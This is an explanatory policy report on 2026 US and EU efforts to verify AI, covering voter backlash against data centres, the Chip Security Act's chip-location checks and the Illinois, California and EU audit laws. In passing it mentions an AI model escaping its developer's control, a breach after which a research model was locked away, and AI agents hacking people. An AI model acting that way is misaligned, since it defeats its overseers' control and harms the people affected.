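Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports on an August 2026 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition to data centres was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This makes it more plausible that data centres moved some votes, but a single survey cannot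 show whether people chose a candidate because of data centres or adopted their candidate's view of them.

Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected candidates backed by AI companies and their allies, though many of these candidates were also Republicans in a bad year for the party. Republicans who changed their minds late did not necessarily benefit. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, said it would stop issuing permits for data centres, but still lost.

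### Why worry about AI turns into data-centre bans

In the August survey, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life in their area and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. One person in this group wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment, which is close to a demand for verification, but most of the reasons concerned water, noise and electricity.

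These answers may understate how much AI itself matters, because people asked an open question tend to give the first reason that occurs to them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good. Those voters opposed data centres in their area, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to them. General distrust of AI and anger about a local data centre overlap, even if few people mention both.

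Voters worried about AI focus on data centres partly because they can do something about them. A town council can refuse planning permission, a right that Ned Lamont, the governor of Connecticut, has defended, but it cannot inspect a training run at Anthropic. The measures on the ballot included outright bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use and requirements for a public vote before construction. Because these measures regulate buildings, they would do little to show whether a model was safe or whether a company had kept a promise about it.

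People can also see a data centre and complain about it, whereas few voters have heard of verification. Candidates have an obvious reason to campaign against a local data centre instead of for verification, because the message is simpler and voters can see whether the candidate has kept the promise.

Local bans could make verification harder. Several analysts expect projects to move to other states, and companies that cannot build large sites might use many smaller ones, which would give inspectors more places to watch. A ban could also help if it left fewer sites overall, but making AI easier to monitor was not an aim of the ballot measures.

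The people who turned worry into specific demands for outside checks were mostly politicians and specialists. Scott Wiener, one of the state lawmakers behind the September statement, won a seat in Congress and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also covers a bipartisan bill with independent audits. Public opinion may still help such proposals by making them less risky to vote for. A member of Congress who supports audits can tell voters that they are guardrails, which most voters say they want, but a member who prefers another kind of guardrail faces less pressure.

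### How long the window stays open

Attention to data centres has grown for more than a year. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public evenly split, with 44% in favour (Brookings, *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Opposition stood at 49% in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 and reached 61% that summer (PBS, *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*). The polls differ in wording, so the exact increase is uncertain. People who live near a data centre are also continually reminded of it, and construction continues whether or not AI is in the news.

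People have no such reminder of an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Attention to it did outlast a single news cycle, since state lawmakers were still citing such incidents in September to argue for verification. In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess what went wrong whenever an AI system malfunctions and to inform Congress's response. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus already had more than two dozen members. By then, though, Congress was also preoccupied with Nvidia's chip sales to China.

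The election created a more predictable opportunity, because the new members will serve for at least two years. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which is enough to hold hearings and advance bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill that the president opposed would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat supported it.

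Democrats may not agree on how to use their majority. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become House speaker in January 2027, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Members are also backing different proposals. Besides audits, they want to ban superintelligence, require kill switches and make companies liable when their agents hack someone. Some of these could go into one bill, but each has its own supporters, and Kingdon's policy windows tend to close when no single proposal emerges.

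The problem may also start to look solved. After the breach, OpenAI said it had deactivated the research model and locked it away, and the companies in the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Thorough audits could show legislators that outside checks are workable, but even superficial ones would let opponents of a legal duty say that auditors are already checking.

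## Attaching verification to export controls: the Chip Security Act

Politicians can vote for a verification requirement without caring about AI verification. By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring a way to check the location of exported AI chips, mainly because members of both parties wanted to stop smugglers from taking them to China. The United States bans the sale of some advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which make certain foreign sales illegal without a government licence. The Chip Security Act would help enforce these controls.

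### A goal that both parties shared

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of his company's AI chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. News organisations had by then documented several smuggling routes. Nvidia had said that it could not track its products after selling them, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, said that much of the technology needed to track them was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts told Reuters the same, as reported in Bangkok Post's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. Google was already tracking its own AI chips across its data centres, according to two people who knew its operations.

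Foster wanted regulators to verify where chips were and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill he introduced with seven colleagues on 15 May dealt with verifying location. Its eight sponsors were split evenly between the two parties. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) says the bill was meant to address reports of chips being smuggled into China.

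That aim attracted groups that agree on little else. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish lobbying group, quoted a former official's estimate that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If so, China would find it increasingly hard to replace smuggled chips with its own. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, favoured the bill. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which is concerned about AI catastrophes, also supported it.

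The bill's aim also limited what opponents could say. Chip companies had to insist that they opposed smuggling, so they argued about the method. In early October 2026 Nvidia did try to play down the problem, calling the diversion found so far insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. But nobody could say how much smuggling went undetected without the information the bill would collect.

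### What the committee version would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Under this version, the Commerce Department would require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. Despite the name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. It could be:

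- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's approved site
- attestations, in which a company certifies that it can account for its chips
- a signal-based check, often called a ping
- another method that Commerce approves

Commerce would choose among them, and one would be enough.

A server in a known place pings the chip and times its reply, which also proves which chip sent it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Signals in optical cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes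 delays. A chip with no internet connection cannot reply at all.

MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Infobae, reports that signal checks are the hardest of the three named methods to evade. Even so, the bill moved away from requiring them. The original text, which the Office of Representative Huizenga published as *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on each chip within 180 days. Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) already allowed the wider choice of methods. It would have accepted attestations only from US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, and only if they kept secure and continuous control of the chips.

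The deadlines also became longer, as Rehman (2026) shows in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Final rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
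| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 3 December. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bill and two others on chip exports had undergone "minimal changes", and that Commerce would still have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The deadlines in the final text could be different.

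### "Potentially infeasible"

Three weeks before the committee vote, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main lobbying group, said that its members could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). This objection is stronger against the original bill than against the version the committee approved, which would let Commerce accept inspections or signed statements that don't require new chip features.

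Other critics worry about trust abroad. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify locations, but warns that a mandate would make American technology look controlled by the US government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law recalls the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed to give the government access to private communications. Only one commercial phone included it. The Center also argues that some kinds of location data are easy to fake and that nobody has shown that the methods work at scale.

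The comparison with Clipper is weaker than it looks, because a reply to a ping need not reveal what a customer is computing, whereas Clipper was built to let the government decrypt what people said. But a careless design could still let hackers in, and Chinese officials already fear hidden controls in American chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed out that Nvidia had itself called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also complained of a Catch-22, because trade groups wanted proof that the technology worked worldwide before anyone was required to use it. A testing period would partly meet the trade groups' demand, and the March version of the bill allows a year before the duty begins.

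Supporters conceded that someone might evade the checks. Senator Tom Cotton, who was promoting the Senate version, wrote in a March letter that "no tool is foolproof". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that software checks would still deter large smuggling operations, because a big data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That seems right for the clusters that matter most in training frontier models, but the argument is weaker for smugglers who move a few dozen chips at a time.

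### What it would cost, and for whom

The Congressional Budget Office published its cost estimate for the bill, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), on 1 May. It expected Commerce to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. This is very little for checking a global trade, and ten people could not carry out many inspections, so companies would have to do most of the checking.

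CBO also estimated that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million a year. That estimate covers companies without export licences that would have to answer Commerce's questions. It excludes what licensed exporters would spend on tracking their chips, because the law CBO applies does not count a condition for getting an export licence as a mandate.

In September, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that signal checks would be the cheapest of the three methods, according to MIT Technology Review. If so, Commerce would have little reason to prefer attestations, since signal checks are also the hardest to evade. Companies that dislike signal checks would need arguments other than cost, such as the risk of security flaws or the loss of customers' trust.

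In June, six companies told congressional leaders in a letter that better verification would bring faster export approvals and more sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A seller that can prove where its chips went has a better case for a licence. The letter made it harder for trade groups to claim that they spoke for the whole industry.

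Nvidia's position was less clear. Foster told MIT Technology Review that company representatives, discussing the technical details with him in private, said that of course they could comply, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment, and as a sponsor of the bill, Foster had an interest in making compliance look easy. His account does fit with the company's statement about software, but being able to build a tool doesn't mean Nvidia would accept a legal duty to use it.

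### Into the defence bill

The last action that FastDemocracy lists for the House bill is the committee vote. To avoid a separate vote in each chamber, its supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Lawmakers call it a must-pass bill, and Congress has passed it every year for half a century. A president who dislikes a measure attached to it can block that measure only by vetoing the whole package.

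*Tech* (2026), an item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported on 15 July 2026 that three chip bills would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's version that senior senators had agreed on. These were the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China; and the Match Act, aimed at sales of chipmaking equipment. The item described significant opposition from the tech industry. The Trump administration had not taken a public position.

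Progress after that was slow, partly because Senate Democrats objected to the defence bill's price and to the war with Iran. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved their versions of it, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Negotiators then had to combine the two texts and could drop anything that appeared in only one.

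On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed that a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship with Huang. Beijing called the allegation unfounded. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and American and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether it had smuggled some of them to China. Megaspeed said it complied with export law. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

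Members of Congress soon used the affair to argue for the chip bills. On 9 November Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said he would work to keep the chip restrictions in the final defence bill, and Foster wrote that it was time to get his own bill "across the finish line". The Senate's version of the defence bill already included the restrictions Jeffries wanted to keep, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, also supported adding chip restrictions.

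### Nvidia adopts tracking

On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to answer lawmakers' questions in private, Nvidia announced a tracking programme. It would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, software that can confirm which chips they have and where, so that Commerce can audit them. Nvidia would also visit customers after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

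Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips' performance. The company confirmed to Reuters at the time that the program could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether that would help against smuggling. A year later, Nvidia was presenting much the same ability as a safeguard, which would make it harder for the industry to tell Congress that location checks might be impossible.

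A voluntary programme still lets Nvidia decide which customers it covers and when it ends. Lawmakers also doubted after their interviews that the company could police itself. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, claimed that Huang had said Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, was in charge of export compliance, and that Teter had said it wasn't really him. Nvidia said in Huang's prepared testimony that it had a team working to keep its technology from bad actors, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026).

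On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to include the three bills in the final package, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that this was the first time he had signalled support for the bills. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it.

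### Whether the scandal made the difference

A committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March, and the bill was in the proposed Senate package by 15 July. The scandal broke fifteen weeks later, so it was not the reason the bill was included. It is less clear whether the bill would have survived the final negotiations without the scandal, because a similar measure had failed at that stage a year earlier.

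That measure was the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. It too was in the Senate's defence bill, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders to object. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against it, backed by the White House, and negotiators removed it from the bill. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the measure. Huang replied that he did not know its details.

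| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Chip Security Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect on chipmakers | American customers come first | They or their customers must help show where exported chips are |
| In the Senate's defence bill | Yes | Yes |
| Industry association | Opposed | Opposed |
| White House | Backed its removal | No endorsement by 11 November |
| Nvidia before the final decision | Lobbied against it | Announced its own tracking programme |
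| Result | Negotiators removed it | Cleared for the final bill |

The scandal probably helped at this last stage. Foster said it had increased his colleagues' support for his bill, which was meant to reveal the kind of smuggling alleged against Megaspeed. The scandal also weakened the company that had led the previous year's campaign. Eastland notes that the White House usually lobbies for final changes while negotiators combine the two versions, but this time all three chip bills got through.

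But the two cases also differ in ways unrelated to the scandal. A duty to track chips threatens sales less directly than a rule about who can buy them first. Nvidia may also have seen tracking as a smaller problem than other restrictions. In November 2026, according to a report cited by The Korea Times, it was among the strongest opponents of the AI Overwatch Act's limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

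The election also makes the scandal's effect hard to isolate, because it came five days after the story broke and there is only one case to study. In 2025, opponents who removed a measure from the defence bill could delay it for at least a year, with Republicans still in control of Congress. After the Democrats' victory, opponents had to expect a friendlier House to bring the bill back in January. They therefore had less to gain from removing the measure in December, although a veto would still have been possible.

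For advocates of other kinds of AI verification, the case suggests that preparation matters even if a scandal is what finally gets a measure passed. When the scandal broke, the sponsors already had a text, unanimous committee support and a place in a bill that was very likely to pass. This route also has disadvantages, because a few leaders negotiated the final terms in private, and opponents of a verification duty can get it removed without having to defend that choice in a public vote.

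### What the checks could miss

Rehman, who has no legal training and based her criticism on the March text, objects that "periodic" inspections may be predictable. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at short notice so that the people they inspect cannot hide things first. Chip inspectors face a slightly different problem, because they are looking for something that should be there. Suppose a site should have 10,000 chips and the owner has sold 500 of them to China. An inspector who checks the identities of 100 chips chosen at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. With a week's warning, the owner could not get the sold chips back, but might have time to borrow replacements and hope that the inspector only counts them.

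Commerce could fix this by requiring short notice and identity checks. It could also combine methods. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using signal checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper but easier to fake. Signal checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so inspections would still be useful. The bill would permit such a combination but not require it.

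The strength of Rehman's complaint about deadlines also depends on Commerce, which could act before the deadlines. She suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened them but gives no direct evidence. Some delay makes sense if engineers need to test the tools, but four years is a long wait for stronger ones, and smugglers would know the schedule.

Even a perfect location check would leave large gaps, because it cannot show who is using a chip or for what purpose. A Chinese developer can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, and those chips would pass every check because they have not moved. Commerce issued a rule on such remote access on 16 November, and the AI Overwatch Act also addresses it. The bill also would not affect sales that the government permits. By May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records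 that Lau and colleagues describe, though none had shipped by then.

Under an agreement on AI development, reliable export records would help inspectors look for hidden data centres. But the Act's duty covers chips abroad, and the reports go to the US government. China would learn nothing from them about American data centres, where most of the companies concerned have not had to accept a comparable check.

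The March text allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This record could matter more for such an agreement than it does for smuggling. Rehman wants it to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. If Commerce waits until governments want a treaty, it will have to reconstruct years of sales, including resales by customers.

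Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to confirm that licence before it could connect. This would revive the part of his 2025 proposal that the Chip Security Act left out. It would also place a much heavier burden on buyers, whose chips could stop working if the US government withdrew their licences.

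## Passing laws that require audits and inspections of AI developers

Checking a chip's location can't show whether the developer using it tests its models properly. American state laws at first left developers to report on their own testing. California and New York require the largest companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois became the first state to require one on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit requirement as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification, though no other state requires one yet.

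### What Illinois auditors will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It takes effect for each company on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

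From the same date, the company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

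The auditor does not have to judge whether a company's framework is good enough. If a company promises to delay any model that passes a particular biology test, an auditor can find out whether the company ran the test and kept its promise, but the audit duty does not make the company choose a harder test. The company also has a reason to promise less, because the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

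Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of documents that the company has published. To protect trade secrets and national security, the company may require them to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditors' report, and it must describe and justify the redactions. The state's copy is also redacted, and the Act gives officials no right to the full report, although the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit.

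The state's emergency management agency can itself penalize companies for unpaid fees and for problems with the annual statements that identify them and their owners. Only the attorney general can act on a missed audit, by suing the company for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost a hypothetical $2 million, a company could save money by skipping its first one, unless the attorney general also counted the missing report as a violation. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Companies may worry more about customers' reactions than about the fine.

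### What the sponsors gave up for votes

SB 315 was narrower than the bill its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, first backed. The earlier bill, whose House version came from Representative Daniel Didech, would also have required child protection plans for chatbots that minors were likely to use. Edly-Allen switched to the narrower bill after private negotiations identified "recommendations and red lines", as Moore reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had hired lobbyists in the state capital, and both supported SB 315. Anthropic had also supported the stricter House bill, so at least one of the companies would have accepted stricter requirements.

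Opponents included TechNet, an industry group, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies. The main dispute was over the audit. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, told a committee on 13 May that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor (Schweikert 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

Over the following week, the sponsors amended the bill in response to requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that supported the audits. The sponsors specified who could be an auditor and how companies could protect confidential information. They also delayed the start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the law did not let private citizens sue. Didech said lawmakers had looked for capable auditors and found both small specialist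 firms and large accounting firms, Capitol News Illinois reported.

The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists Curran among the final co-sponsors. Like the specialist senators in arms control, he got something in return for his support, but he asked for far less, and the clearer rules on auditors that he got improved the bill.

The delay may be the most damaging concession. Secure AI's policy director, Scott Wisor, told lawmakers that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, they would grow more than twentyfold between the law's signing and the day the audit requirement takes effect. Capability has no single unit, so the number shouldn't be taken too literally, but auditors will clearly be examining very different models from the ones lawmakers had in mind.

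### California certifies auditors but requires no audits

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also have procedures for suspending an auditor that misrepresents its findings or lets its cybersecurity lapse.

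The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one of these auditors, and it sets no revenue or computing power threshold. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

An early version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that lawmakers later removed this presumption, along with a planned state safety commission. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

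Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $100 million if it lost, and a 50% chance of losing. If certification cut the chance of losing to 20%, it would save the developer $3 million on average, enough to justify a $2 million audit. If the audit served only as useful evidence and cut the chance to 45%, it would save only $500,000. Removing the presumption protected victims who might otherwise have lost good cases because an auditor had missed something, but it also removed much of the reason to buy an audit.

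The weaker bill, SB 813, passed easily. The Assembly approved it by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted the final changes by 37 to 0. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the organisation Fathom as the bill's source.

The companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), set minimum standards for AI audits under any state law. Like SB 813, AB 1405 regulates auditors and does not itself require developers to be audited.

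The California and Illinois laws could be more useful together than separately. Illinois will require audits from January 2028 but has no licensing system for auditors, while California must have its criteria for auditors ready by the same month. Developers could use California-approved auditors for their Illinois audits, though neither law requires this.

### The European Commission can test models itself

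The European Union relies less on auditors that companies hire. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when a company's documents do not show whether the company is complying, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

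The Act presumes that a model poses such systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and it has no revenue test. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the fine could reach $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

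In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. The final law kept the binding duties but let companies use a code of practice to show that they were complying. It also delayed the Commission's enforcement powers until a year after the duties began.

| Law | Duty on developers | Threshold | Who checks | Main concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
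| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | An auditor the developer hires | Later start; no private lawsuits |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | None | Auditors that meet state standards, if a developer hires them | Audits stay voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Give access when the Commission asks | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission or its experts | Code of practice; later enforcement |

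The European power is stronger because the company does not choose the inspector and the fines are much larger. But the Commission decides whether to use that power, while an Illinois audit will take place every year, even if nobody suspects a problem.

### Federal checks in exchange for state laws

Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin wrote in an opinion article for the Slovenian newspaper Delo that the United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. Members of Congress have proposed several such laws.

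| Proposal | Main check | Who would be in charge |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Independent audits, incident reports and ongoing safety assessments | Commerce secretary, with power to issue emergency orders |
| "Duty of care" draft (Senate) | Proof of reasonable precautions on request | Commerce secretary |
| Senator Mark Warner's framework | A process to test and verify models | NIST, the federal standards agency |
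| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (both chambers) | Plans before development and approval before release | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring. This power goes further than that of an auditor in Illinois, who can only report findings.

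The Senate draft is less specific. According to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), it would impose a duty of care requiring developers to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This could adapt to new dangers better than a fixed list of tests, but someone would have to decide which steps were reasonable and check that the company's evidence was true.

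Warner also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The federal testing process in the table comes from the broader framework he published in July, which would also ban software designed to bypass AI safety controls.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by banning superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules. That department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements on a ban. Some critics object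 to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would partly address this objection.

Both parties might accept a bargain that creates federal checks and overrides state laws (known as pre-emption). Companies would follow one set of rules instead of several, and the federal government would gain powers that no state has. OpenAI and Anthropic both prefer a national standard. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration also strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers, but Illinois enacted one anyway.

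The difficulty is how much state law a federal rule should override. A federal ceiling would replace stricter state laws as well as weaker ones, while a federal floor would apply everywhere but leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that in November Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, was reworking it to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

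Trahan's version would give companies much less in return for federal audits. If Illinois kept a stricter audit, companies would still have to pass it. Republicans who supported federal checks mainly to get uniform rules would have less reason to vote for them. But Democrats have little reason to accept a federal ceiling on state rules after winning both chambers of Congress, especially if it would remove the country's only compulsory AI safety audit.

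States have also made the bargain less urgent. Their laws share so many definitions and duties that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers them an effective national standard. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill partly for this reason. A company that already has most of the uniformity it wants may not concede much to get a federal law.

The Illinois law contains a possible compromise. A company can comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state has designated that standard as equivalent. Illinois will designate only a standard that requires audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could therefore spare companies a second audit without overriding Illinois law, but Illinois officials would decide whether the federal audit was good enough, and companies may find that too uncertain.

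### Getting a bill through the new Congress

The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House gives supporters of audits somewhere to work out a compromise. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to help write bills and respond to incidents. But it is an informal group that cannot send a bill to the House floor or force a company to hand over documents, so it will depend on committee leaders.

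Those leaders have their own interests to protect, and some have already lobbied against a special House panel on AI. On 1 December, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, to remain Senate Democratic leader. Lau and colleagues note that Schumer has not taken a position on such a committee. The proposals could add to the rivalry because they give power to different departments. A planned "kill switch" bill, which is not in the table, would let the homeland security secretary order some AI systems to shut down, and a different set of committees would probably want to oversee that.

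Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, so they need at least four Republicans to get a bill to the president, and many more to override a veto. President Trump has criticised what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, but it is unclear from that remark whether he would veto a domestic audit law that also overrode state rules. He might be more open to such a law because he opposes state laws, but Democrats are now less likely to offer him one.

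Supporters could attach an audit requirement to a bill that Congress has to pass, as supporters of chip tracking did. Chip tracking had an advantage, though, because it was aimed mainly at smuggling to China, while audits would apply to American companies. States could also continue to act without Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and several new Democratic attorneys general could enforce laws like Illinois's if their states passed them.

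### Who would do the checking

A government can pass a law much faster than it can hire people to enforce it. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US federal testing centre, now called CAISSI, at only $15 million, while the UK AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year and British developers released one, according to the Stanford AI Index, which Lee and Hedlin cite.

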